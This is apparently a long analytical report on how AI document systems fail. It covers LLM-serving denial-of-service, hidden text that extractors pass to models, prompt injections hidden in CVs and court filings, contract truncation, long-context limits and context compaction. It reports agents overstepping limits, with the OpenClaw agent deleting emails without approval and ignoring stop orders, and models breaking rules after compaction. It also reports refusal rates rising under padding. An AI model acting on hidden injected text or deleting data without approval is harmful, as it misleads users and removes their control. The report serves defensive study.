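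The hardware makes this result less alarming. The server had four RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards from 2018, each with 11 gigabytes of memory, and ran a model with only 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It used a general-purpose library instead of dedicated serving software. The abstract mentions commercial services just before saying that the attack can cut throughput to 1%, but the researchers measured the collapse on private machines and made only limited trial queries to commercial services. However, a much larger server, with eight Ascend 910B processors and a 70-billion-parameter model, also eventually collapsed when it handled requests strictly in order of arrival.

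Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, argue that long replies alone are a weak attack on modern serving software. Such software uses continuous batching. At every step it generates one token for each of many requests, and it admits a new request whenever one finishes. So a very long reply occupies one place in the batch while shorter replies come and go in the others. The researchers ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one L40S card with 48 gigabytes of memory and allowed 16 places in the batch. When between half and three quarters of the requests were malicious, normal users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token.

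This protection lasts only while there is enough memory, because every request in the batch shares the same key-value cache. The Fill and Squeeze attack first fills the cache with long replies. The next request in the queue then doesn't fit, and smaller requests behind it must wait too because the scheduler doesn't skip ahead. The attack then adds just enough load to repeatedly push the server over its memory limit. Each time, the server evicts a request it has already started and must later rebuild that request's cache. The attacker estimates how full the memory is from the delay between tokens in the replies it receives.

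These are the average waits for the first token, in seconds, on a single card:

| Model | No attack | Strongest older attack | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary text | Fill and Squeeze, optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

Each of these Fill and Squeeze runs cost the attacker less than a dollar. The older attacks did better than the paper's argument suggests. On the DeepSeek model, one of them raised the wait from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds, more than Fill and Squeeze did with ordinary text. It also forced hundreds of evictions, so it had evidently filled the memory, though it wasn't designed to. This fits the ThinkTrap result, where the server failed when its memory ran out.

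The scheduler tests were also small, using models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the attacker's timing method needed training on hardware like the victim's. The attack stopped working when Wang and colleagues spread one model over all eight cards in their server without increasing the attack's strength. An attacker would need far more traffic to fill the memory of a large commercial service, though less during busy periods, when normal users have already filled part of it. A company that runs its own model on one or two cards is much more exposed, both to attackers and to bulk loads from its own staff.

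### Limits, budgets and queues

The protection that uses the fewest resources is to check limits before reserving memory. A program can read an image's dimensions from the start of the file before decoding the rest, and it can count a document's tokens before passing it to the model. A file's stated size can be false, so the program should also count bytes as it downloads or decompresses the file, and stop at the limit. For the supplier contracts, the company might allow 50 megabytes on arrival, 500 megabytes after expansion and 300 pages. A genuine contract with a thousand-page annex would exceed the page limit, so someone has to handle such exceptions.

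Cloudflare's proxy had a limit and checked it, but had no sensible response to an input that exceeded it. When one file in a bulk load exceeds a limit, the system should usually refuse that file, record the reason and continue with the others.

A budget for each user prevents one person from taking all of a service's capacity, but it should count generated tokens and memory as well as requests. Ten requests a minute produce 5,000 tokens if each reply is 500 tokens long, but 327,680 if each reply runs to 32,768 tokens, as ThinkTrap's server allowed. The budget should also apply to the organisation that pays, because an attacker can open several accounts. However, a customer with 10,000 contracts to load overnight looks much like an attacker, so large legitimate jobs need their own allowance.

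Admission control means starting a job only when there is room for it. Suppose a server has 33 gigabytes free for the key-value cache of the 80-layer model, enough for 100,000 tokens. If each request needs up to 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, the server can safely admit ten, and the eleventh must wait. This avoids evictions, but most replies will be shorter than 2,000 tokens, so some reserved memory will go unused. vLLM instead admits more requests and evicts some if memory runs short, which is more efficient in normal use but makes the Squeeze part of the attack possible.

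The order in which a server handles requests also affects how well it withstands an attack. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gives each request a turn of 1,024 tokens and then sends it to the back of the queue. It kept their larger server working under attack by a single user, but it slowed long answers, and many attackers at once could still cause long delays. They also tried a detector that stopped replies containing repeated phrases. It reduced throughput from the start, and the server still collapsed after several tens of malicious prompts because the long replies were too varied to look repetitive. Wang and colleagues suggest letting small requests skip ahead when the first in the queue does not fit. This removes most of the blocking, but if small requests keep arriving, a user with a long document may never get a turn.

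Programs often resend requests that were refused. After Cloudflare restored its good file, a backlog of logins and retries overloaded its customer dashboard for most of an hour. Programs should wait longer before each retry and eventually give up.

Timeouts stop any job that runs too long, including slow downloads and endless reasoning. They waste the work already done, and a system that retries automatically will waste it again. If a contract takes ten minutes to fail and the system retries it every ten minutes, that contract occupies a worker permanently. The system should set a file aside for a person to review after two or three failures.

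Separate workers limit how much one bad input can stop. The company could load contracts on one group of machines and answer employees' questions on another, so that a crash in the first group would delay new contracts without interrupting the answers. Parser sandboxes isolate individual files in the same way. Separation leaves some equipment idle, because the company can't use the question-answering machines to load contracts at night without giving up some of that separation.

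### Staged release and the last good version

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and automatically reversed a release if problems appeared. It did not do this for configuration files such as the feature list. *Code Orange* (2025), the plan Cloudflare published that December, explains that configuration changes could reach 90% of its servers within seconds. This speed was deliberate, because bots change their behaviour quickly and the model needs fresh data. On 5 December, before the plan was published, another rapid configuration change interrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

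Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that the work was complete. Most internal configuration changes now spread gradually while software monitors the results, and some services run as separate copies for different groups of customers, with free customers receiving changes first. If a server can't read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare's own assessment, which is plausible, is that the same mistake would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

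The company with the contracts could similarly load its documents in stages, starting with 100 and watching memory use, processing time and errors before loading the other 9,900. This would reveal a fault shared by many documents, such as a scanner setting that makes every page ten times too large. It would probably miss a single malicious contract, so the limits on each file still have to work.

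Returning to the last good version is quick and doesn't require a diagnosis first. Cloudflare restored most traffic within six minutes of halting the bad files. The method only suits data that the system replaces regularly. A new contract, for example, has no earlier version. Old data can also be dangerous. Detection weakens only slightly with a day-old list of bot features, but day-old permissions may let a dismissed employee read every contract in the archive.

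### When a check fails, should the input go through?

If a check stops working and there is no earlier version to use, the system must either block everything that depends on the check (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). Cloudflare now decides case by case. It chose to fail open for its bot detector, because a website that admits some bots for an hour is better than one that admits nobody. During the November outage, its Access product, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed. Users whose logins failed saw an error page and could not reach the applications. That is the right result for a login check, even though it locked out authorized users.

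Failing open is riskier when someone may want the check to fail. If a system switches off a detector that crashes, an attacker can bypass the detector by sending input that crashes it. For example, an attacker could overload an input classifier with long documents, then send the real attack while the classifier is down. Failing open is reasonable when bypassing the check would gain an attacker little, or when another safeguard remains in place.

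The choice also has to be consistent between components. The older proxy failed open, keeping traffic moving when the feature file failed, but it recorded a bot score of zero. Customers' rules treated that score as a sign of a bot and blocked the visitors. A separate value meaning "no score available" would have let each customer choose what to do.

Unlike a website, a document system can hold new contracts in a queue if the classifier fails, because few contracts need an answer within a second. Meanwhile, it can continue to answer questions from the contracts it has already checked. If somebody needs a new contract urgently, a person can read it directly, and the company can keep it away from any agent that sends email or makes payments until the classifier is working again.

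## Does the model read the same document that a person sees?

A contract can open safely and stay within every size limit but still give the model different text from what a person sees. A purchasing manager reads the page as Word or a PDF viewer displays it, while the model usually reads text that an extractor has taken from the file, often without rendering the page. If the two versions give different prices, the manager can approve one price while an agent pays the other.

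### How one file can hold two versions

A PDF stores characters as numeric codes. To draw the page, a viewer looks up each code in a font, which supplies a shape. To extract the text, a program looks up the same code in a separate table of letters. The table lets people search and copy text set in unusual fonts, but the PDF standard does not require the shapes and the letters to match. If the table is missing, each extractor uses its own method to infer the letters.

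A PDF can also attach replacement text to part of a page for screen readers, the programs that read documents aloud to blind people. It can store words in a different order from the one people see. And it can contain text that nobody sees because it is white, lies outside the page or belongs to a layer that is switched off.

Office files create even more opportunities for the model's text to differ from what a person sees, because they spread their content over many files inside a compressed archive. An Excel cell can store 1,000,000 with a format that displays thousands, so the screen shows $1,000 while most extractors return 1,000,000. A cell with a formula also stores its last result. Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file, but most extractors copy the old result. The file also contains hidden columns, comments, speaker notes, image descriptions and document properties,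 and extractors differ in which of these they include.

These differences often arise without any attacker. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, checked 2,229 files from a research collection and government data portals. In 7% of the spreadsheets, at least one displayed value differed materially from the stored one. Hidden text appeared in 7% of the Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of the presentations. Some extractors also drop visible text, such as footers, which 56% of the Word documents had. If a supplier states in a footer that all prices exclude tax, a model that never receives the footer will understate every price.

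The displayed value can also mislead a model. If a cell stores the true figure of $1,000,000 but displays it as $1,000 under the heading "in thousands", a model that reads the displayed value without the heading will be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### PDFs with a split view

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, looked for these differences systematically. They used a language model to go through a machine-readable version of the PDF standard and suggest where programs might disagree. They then generated test files, ran them through several PDF programs and kept only the disagreements they could reproduce. They identified 25 distinct gaps between the page and the extracted text from 532 groups of test files. Eleven of the gaps hide text from the reader, eight rely on incomplete font information, three replace the visible text with other text, and three change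 its order.

The researchers made a one-page PDF for each of the 25 gaps and ran them all through 16 processing systems. Every gap worked on at least one system. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest gaps, with 9, while the open-source library Pdfium had 22. Six of the systems only extract text, as a RAG system would, and these had between 10 and 20 gaps each.

To test whether the wrong text reached the models' answers, Liu and Ming put each gap into a short, realistic document. Some documents contained a false claim that only an extractor would find, and in others the extractor would find a wrong answer in place of the visible one. In March 2026 they submitted these documents to seven commercial platforms, ten times each, with ordinary requests for a summary or an answer. Gemini 3 repeated false content for 12 of the 25 gaps and GPT-5.4 for 21, and the other five platforms fell in between.

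A gap counted if it worked even once in ten attempts, but 161 of the 169 successful combinations of attack and platform worked at least eight times. In 1,260 control runs with the gaps removed, no model produced the false content. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the platforms pass on what their extractors return. It can't show how often this happens with real documents, because it gives an obscure font defect the same weight as white text.

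### Two studies of Office files

Li tested ten extractors and found 31 places in Office files where the output of at least one differed from what people see. Extractors added invisible content in 19 of these places and lost visible content in 12. Li then built five misleading documents, none of which contained instructions to the model. Four chat assistants and four coding agents (systems that write and run programs) each received every document ten times. An attack succeeded if the system gave the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

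| What the document did | Chat assistants misled, of 40 trials | Coding agents misled, of 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed a different number from the stored one | 40 | 30 |
| Arranged a slide so that extractors reversed a clause | 35 | 5 |
| Hid a false security certification | 30 | 22 |
| Hid a prefix that turned "authorized" into "unauthorized" | 29 | 20 |
| Put a safety limit in the footer | 16 | 30 |

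In the reversed clause, a person reading the slide sees that the contractor indemnifies the client, but many extractors return the words in the opposite order. Overall, 64% of the 400 trials succeeded. Most of these tests used only one document for each attack, so the percentages describe these particular files better than they describe the attacks in general.

*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used more documents. Two of the five researchers also wrote the PDF study, so Li's work is the more independent confirmation. The team found 21 ways to make an Office file show one fact on screen and give an extractor another. For each, they built ten files from excerpts of financial reports, 210 in all. They queried four commercial services through their programming interfaces, ten times per file, and the services returned the planted fact in 48% to 76% of the trials. Seven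 web chatbots, which were given each file once, returned it in 52% to 76% of trials.

Liu and colleagues looked only for planted content and excluded white text and speaker notes, while Li also looked for lost content. The difference matters when choosing a loader, the component that opens a file and hands its text to the system. For Word files, Liu and colleagues found that the library python-docx returned planted text in only one of eight cases, the best result of any tool. In Li's tests, the same library dropped six kinds of visible content, including headers, footers and footnotes. It avoids most hidden text because it reads little of the file. A more thorough loader would recover the footers but let in more of the hidden text.

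### The loader and the model

Both Office studies attribute the errors mainly to the loader. To isolate its effect, Li used a common loader to extract the text of four of the misleading documents and gave it to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. All three models gave the false answer in every trial, but they were right every time when given text from versions that were not misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items and found that they matched, because the loader had returned every figure in its stored form.

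Liu and colleagues tested three Claude models of different capabilities in Anthropic's chat application, which reads Office files with the same tools whichever model the user picks. All three repeated planted facts from the same 16 of the 21 constructions. A loader's version and settings can matter too. Version 3.8.3 of the converter pandoc missed text placed off the page, but version 3.10 included it, so an operator could change what the model reads with a routine software update.

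The choice of model matters more when the model decides how to open a file. Li tested four models in Notion, a document application. All four started with extracted text. Two, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were wrong in all 50 trials. Grok 4.6 also looked at an image of the page and was right in all 50. Among the coding agents, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity often inspected the parts of the file directly, and the attacks misled them in fewer than a quarter of trials. A model can't correct an error if the extracted text gives no sign of one, but an agent with access to the original file can sometimes find the discrepancy.

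### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants have used hidden text for years. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%, for containing hidden text meant to influence a screening system.

The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, but the evidence for that is weak. In a manual check, about 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms, and removing these would reduce the share to about 0.9%. The detector also missed some manipulated CVs. The researchers found none in a sample of 100 that both their methods had passed, but a sample that small could easily miss a rate of 1% or 2%, which would be enough to double the total.

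According to the abstract, the practice has increased over the past one to two years. In the collection dating back to 2019, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The number of manipulated CVs in the company's newer collection kept growing because total applications grew.

More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden qualifications, such as lists of skills or invented experience, but no instructions. By the study's percentages, only about 140 CVs in the whole collection contained commands to the system, roughly 7 in 10,000. Applicants were hiding skills before language models became common in recruitment, because older software also searched for keywords. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding skills remains popular partly because many systems sort a CV into fields such as skills and education before scoring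 it, and a command doesn't fit into those fields as a false skill does.

A list of skills hidden in a CV contains no command for an input classifier to detect. Zhang and colleagues tried three general prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of them manipulated. Two caught 7 and 5 of the manipulated CVs. The third caught 87 but also flagged almost all of the honest ones. The best clue is that the applicant hid the text, which a program can discover only by comparing the text the model reads with the page a person sees.

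The study measured how often applicants tried this, not whether it got them interviews. *ResumeShield* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for such attacks, cites controlled experiments on hidden self-promotion. It improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few cheated, but the advantage collapsed when many did.

### Hidden text in court

In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, filed motions containing tiny white text. According to EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026), which quotes the decision, the text contained instructions for any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with his filing. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that it also contained instructions for AI systems to treat an earlier ruling against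 him as an error.

According to Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the court doesn't use an AI system, so the instructions had none to influence. Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reviewing the documents on paper. On 31 July the court ordered Elliott to explain himself. Elliott continued to hide text in his filings, but the new text consisted of jokes, including a link to a SpongeBob clip.

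On 6 August the judge found the conduct incompatible with the good faith that court rules require of anyone who signs a filing. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court. Elliott must now file everything on paper and in person, which also blocks injections hidden in white text because the text doesn't survive printing.

Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* reports that lawyers in a Brazilian labour court had tried the same trick earlier in 2026, and that the court caught and fined them. A court can deter this kind of attack because it knows who filed each document and can punish them. A company can likewise deter a supplier it has a contract with, but not the anonymous author of a web page.

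### Reading the page instead of the file

An AI system can work from the visible page, as the Connecticut court did. It can turn the pages into images, as the strictest file rebuilders do, and extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR) or a model that accepts images. Hidden text and false character tables then have no effect because neither appears in the images.

Drawing the pages and running OCR is slow, taking more than 20 seconds per PDF in Liu and Ming's tests on academic papers. At that speed, 10,000 contracts would take about 56 hours on one machine, or about three hours on 20. OCR can also misread a digit in a price, which can do as much damage as a digit planted by an attacker.

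Providers may use this method only for short files because of its cost. In Gemini's web chat, none of Liu and Ming's 25 gaps worked when the file had 80 pages or fewer. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked, and users got no notice that the protection was gone. The researchers inferred that the service had switched to extracting text. A company that merged ten 15-page contracts into one PDF could have lost the protection. Google may have changed the service since, so an operator should test it with both short and long files.

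### Comparing the two versions

The system can also keep the extracted text and check it against the page. The researchers measured several ways of doing this on different documents and machines, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Time per file | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules find hidden text, then a model judges it (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.35 seconds | 86.1% of flags correct | Finds only the hiding methods in its rules |
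| A model compares page images with extracted text (Zhang and colleagues) | 24.8 seconds | 92.7% of flags correct | Sometimes reports differences that don't exist |
| A scanner looks for suspicious structures in a PDF (Liu and Ming) | Under 0.3 seconds | Detected all 25 known gaps | Many false alarms on academic papers |
| Prism rebuilds the visible text of an Office file (Li) | 0.0005 seconds | Corrected all 28 additional test files | Can't determine page layout |

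The rules in the first row cost about a hundredth of a cent per CV, compared with 1.3 cents for the full comparison. The full comparison also had trouble with long files. About a quarter of the CVs in the test lacked a valid result from one or both methods, mainly because the comparison timed out. Contracts are usually longer than CVs, so a company would have to compare them a page at a time.

The scanner's perfect result means little, because Liu and Ming wrote its rules for those same 25 gaps. It raised a high-confidence font warning for 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these warnings, and all were harmless, mostly caused by academic typesetting software. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look, but not relying on it alone to block files.

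Structural warnings are no more decisive for Office files. Liu and colleagues looked for their 21 constructions in 4,263 ordinary documents and found at least one in 17.5%. Sixteen were absent or appeared in less than 2% of files of the relevant type, so they are worth an alert. Image descriptions, hidden columns and labelled links are too common to be useful warnings.

### Rebuilding the visible text

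Li's defence, Prism, converts an Office file to one consistent form before the model sees it. Prism collects the pieces of text, discards those that the normal view hides, applies the number formats, and joins the pieces in order. It can do most of this without rendering the document, because the Office standard specifies when text is hidden and how numbers should look.

The standard leaves some things unspecified, such as the reading order of the boxes on a slide. For these cases, Prism draws the page with two separate programs, has a model transcribe each image and compares the results. If they disagree, it reports the passage as ambiguous. This check takes about 12 seconds per document. In Li's sample, 21% of Word documents had text boxes or drawings that might need it. At that rate, about 2,100 of 10,000 Word contracts would need checking, which would take about seven hours on one machine.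 Nearly every presentation would need this check.

Prism corrected all five original attacks. The 28 additional files varied the wording, the values and some of the hiding places, but they used the same four basic methods, so they don't test how Prism handles a new one. Prism does not yet cover chart text or print headers in Excel, and it can miss text that is too small to read. Li also doesn't mention recalculating formulas, so Prism would probably miss the outdated results that Liu and colleagues exploited.

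Prism can also check another loader's output instead of replacing it. In this mode it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%. At that rate the company would have to review about 260 harmless contracts. Some of the flags would probably still be useful, because several of the five files contained text that people couldn't see.

### What the visible version leaves out

Removing everything invisible also removes content that people need. Blind readers rely on image descriptions, so a blind employee and a sighted colleague already get different versions of the same contract. If a supplier uses an image description to explain a price chart, the model may need it too. Hidden columns often hold the data behind a visible total, and speaker notes may explain a slide that shows only a picture. Scanning software commonly adds the text it recognises as an invisible layer over each page image, so a filter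 that deleted all invisible text from such a PDF would leave no text to extract.

So the system should label hidden text with its source instead of deleting it. Liu and colleagues propose something similar, in which each piece of text keeps a record of its source and its role in the document. For the contracts, the company could answer questions about prices and obligations from the visible text alone, since that is what the parties read and signed, and search the hidden text only when an employee asks for it. The company has to separate the two in the index, because labels in a prompt are unreliable.

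None of these methods protects against visible harmful text. They look for differences between the page and the extraction, and a false price printed in an ordinary table is the same in both. The same is true of an instruction in normal type on page 13 for an AI system to approve the supplier's invoices. Finding that instruction requires judging what the text means, which is a separate and harder problem. A person who reached page 13 would probably notice it, but the company loaded 150,000 pages into the system so that nobody would have to read them. Prism is also slightly exposed itself, because the model that transcribes its page images reads any visible instructions on them. Li leaves that risk to future work.

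## What goes wrong when there is more text than the model can use?

Even if the company's loader extracts every contract correctly, the model's answers can still be wrong because there is so much text. A program may cut a contract short before the model receives it. The model may receive the whole contract but use it poorly. Or, in a long session, compaction may replace the important passage with a summary that leaves it out. In each case the user gets a fluent answer that overlooks something, but each problem needs a different remedy.

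### A contract review that stopped at 10,000 characters

In February 2025 President Trump gave US government agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, has about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care, joined the government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, on 17 March. By the next day he had written a program that used a language model to flag VA contracts as inessential, or "MUNCHABLE". ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported in June that the program had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research.

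The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, but at six characters per word, including the space, it is closer to 1,700. The model would have received about six pages of one of the company's 15-page contracts. The program used the same opening pages twice, once to extract details such as the contract's value and once to decide whether the VA could cancel it.

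This cut probably helps explain why the model classed as munchable a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model marked every detail of the contract as "not found", saw no evidence of essential medical work and assumed the services were administrative. The full contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices. The missing text doesn't explain why the model treated a lack of evidence as a reason to cancel. The cut also led the model to miss contracts it was meant to flag. The prompt told it to flag diversity programmes, but it flagged very few, and procurement experts said that the first pages of a contract rarely mention them.

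Other errors came from the prompt and would have occurred even if the model had read every page. The model correctly recognised a contract for internet service but flagged it anyway, because the prompt exempted only work "directly supporting patient care" and did not properly define that phrase. It flagged more than 500 other contracts because the prompt listed their work as easy for VA staff to take over.

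The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica traces the wrong values to outdated versions of contracts and irrelevant numbers on the page, and its experts considered the older OpenAI models unfit for complex tasks. A public database already held the correct values. Even without it, counting how often each value appeared would have revealed a thousand identical ones. ProPublica doesn't say how many of the 2,000 flags each cause explains, so the share due to truncation is unknown.

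Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. He stressed that other people would vet his list, nobody terminated a contract without human review, and VA staff later corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

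### Recording which pages the model received

Lavingia's program could have compared the length of each contract with its own limit and reported the difference. A document system should do this for every file, recording how many pages the file has, how many yielded text and which ones the model received. Ordinary software has to keep this record because a model can't count pages it never received. The system can then state that an answer is based on pages 1 to 6 of 15.

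Whether a partial reading is good enough depends on the question. If the model finds a termination clause on page 4 of a 15-page contract, the clause exists, although an amendment on page 14 may have changed it. Finding no such clause in six pages is almost no evidence about the other nine. So the system can report what a partial reading found, with a warning, but it should not report that something is absent until the model has received every page. When the result is "not found", the system should send the contract to a person.

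A rule this strict will delay some good contracts, for example when the scanner produces one unreadable page. Also, the record can show that the model received page 13, but not that the page influenced the answer.

### How well do current models use long inputs?

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models simple agent tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. The tasks came in harmless and harmful versions. They included step-by-step instructions so that any failure would come from the length of the text, not the difficulty of the task. In the main test, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

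| Model | Listed context window, in tokens | Result with 200,000 tokens of random padding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%; refusals rose from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Score on harmless tasks fell to zero; refusals fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Score on harmless tasks fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Refusals stayed very high; harmless tasks had no test beyond 10,000 tokens |

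Grok's refusals fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but according to the body of the paper they halved, which would be about 40%. It is also unclear how 200,000 tokens fitted into DeepSeek's context window. If the service silently truncated the input, DeepSeek's results partly reflect that truncation. GPT-4.1-nano's performance fell further at 800,000 tokens, though it refused less often than at 200,000.

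Random tokens are also unlike anything in a company's archive. GPT-4.1-nano performed better when the padding came from novels or encyclopaedia articles, and worst when it described other tasks. This suggests that contracts may cause problems too, because they are full of demands. Padding did less damage when it came before the task, so an operator should put the question after the documents.

These models are old, and the best current ones are much better at finding a stated fact. OpenAI's eight-needle test checks whether a model can pick out the right one of eight similar passages in a long text. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. For a question such as "What notice period did we agree with this supplier?", length is no longer much of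 an obstacle to a model this capable, as long as the contract is in its context window.

Questions that depend on many passages at once are still difficult for models. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) separates recall, where the answer is a fact in the text, from state tracking, where the model has to work out the result of a long series of changes. At 512,000 tokens, five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored close to the maximum on recall. On three of the state-tracking tasks, such as following coins as they move between piles, they were often no better than a naive guessing strategy. Similarly, if a supplier has a master agreement and eleven amendments that each change a few prices, a model that misses one amendment can get the current price wrong.

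Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, which made the test harder than normal use in one respect. An agent that listed the amendments and wrote a short program to apply them in order might do much better. The researchers also tested models a step behind the newest, at medium reasoning effort.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens and more. Several models did well at first, but scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses between fixed answers, lost accuracy as texts grew, even at lengths a single contract could reach. On one set of documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000, though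 the longer documents may also have been harder in other ways. All three models made least use of evidence near the middle of the text. Classifiers that screen text for unsafe content have a similar weakness. *LongGuard* (2026) found that their detection rate fell by about 50 percentage points on average when inputs became 128 times as long.

### Reading in parts

The company can avoid long inputs by asking about one contract at a time. To find the contracts with no termination clause, it would ask the model the same question 10,000 times, each time with a different 6,000-token contract. At Astra's list price for short prompts, $10 per million tokens, the input would cost about $600, half as much as reading the collection in 65 huge pieces. The company would also get a separate answer for each contract, and a program could count the answers.

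*Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system of this kind that collects evidence of which software healthcare organisations use. Each model call has one task and a capped input. Every claim needs a quotation, which an ordinary program compares with the page character by character. The check is necessary because the model sometimes splices separate pieces of text into one quotation. It did so in 6% of quotations when it had one finding to report in a call, and in 15% when it had four to seven.

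An exact quotation proves that the words are on the page, but not that they support the claim or that the model found everything relevant. The caps in this system also truncate the text. One step receives at most 6,000 characters, even less than Lavingia's program allowed, and the paper suggests giving it more. A cap does no harm when the question concerns only the text within it or when other calls cover the rest. Reading a document in parts can also separate a clause from its exception, and a final step can join them only if the model reported both.

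### The deleted inbox

An agent that works through an archive for hours fills its context window with documents, search results and its own notes, and then has to compact them into a summary. The full history usually still exists in storage, and *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) explains why agents seldom go back to it. With Claude Fable 5, writing a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes for every question. So agents carry one summary forward, and each later compaction summarises the earlier summary. The model has to write the summary before anyone knows the next question, and it no longer sees whatever the summary omits.

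In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which of her emails she might archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began deleting mail. A screenshot shows her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it continued. She said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says hundreds of emails were deleted, but its text is labelled as AI-generated.

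Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during the compaction. This is her own diagnosis, not the finding of an investigation. It is plausible, but it can't explain why the agent kept going when she ordered it to stop, because she gave those orders after it had started deleting.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested her explanation with an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Compaction took place once the context passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then said "Continue" or something similar, and never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

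The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%). In the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%). The sessions continued from only 20 different summaries, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the experiment makes Yue's diagnosis considerably more credible.

### How often does compaction remove a rule?

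*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a larger test with seven models and 1,323 episodes. Each episode began with a rule, continued with a series of harmless tasks and ended with a request that would break the rule. Five of the nine rules were specific to an organisation, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The other four were general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database.

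No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke rules in 30% of episodes, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. In a check on five of the models, they never broke the rule in the 90 cases where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 cases where the summary dropped it. That rate is almost the same as the inbox result and close to the 47% of episodes in which models did the forbidden thing when nobody had stated a rule.

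Violations of the organisation's own rules rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general norms, which models have learned in training, rose by 6. A company that checks only whether its agent still refuses obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem. Which model wrote the summary also mattered more than which model acted on it. In a small test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it used its own summary and in 53% when it used one written by DeepSeek.

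Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30% should not be read as a rate for everyday use. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%. But existing tools did no better. With DeepSeek as the model, the summariser in LangMem, a memory library for agents, led to violations in 19 of 20 runs, and an AutoGen component that keeps only the latest messages led to violations in all 20.

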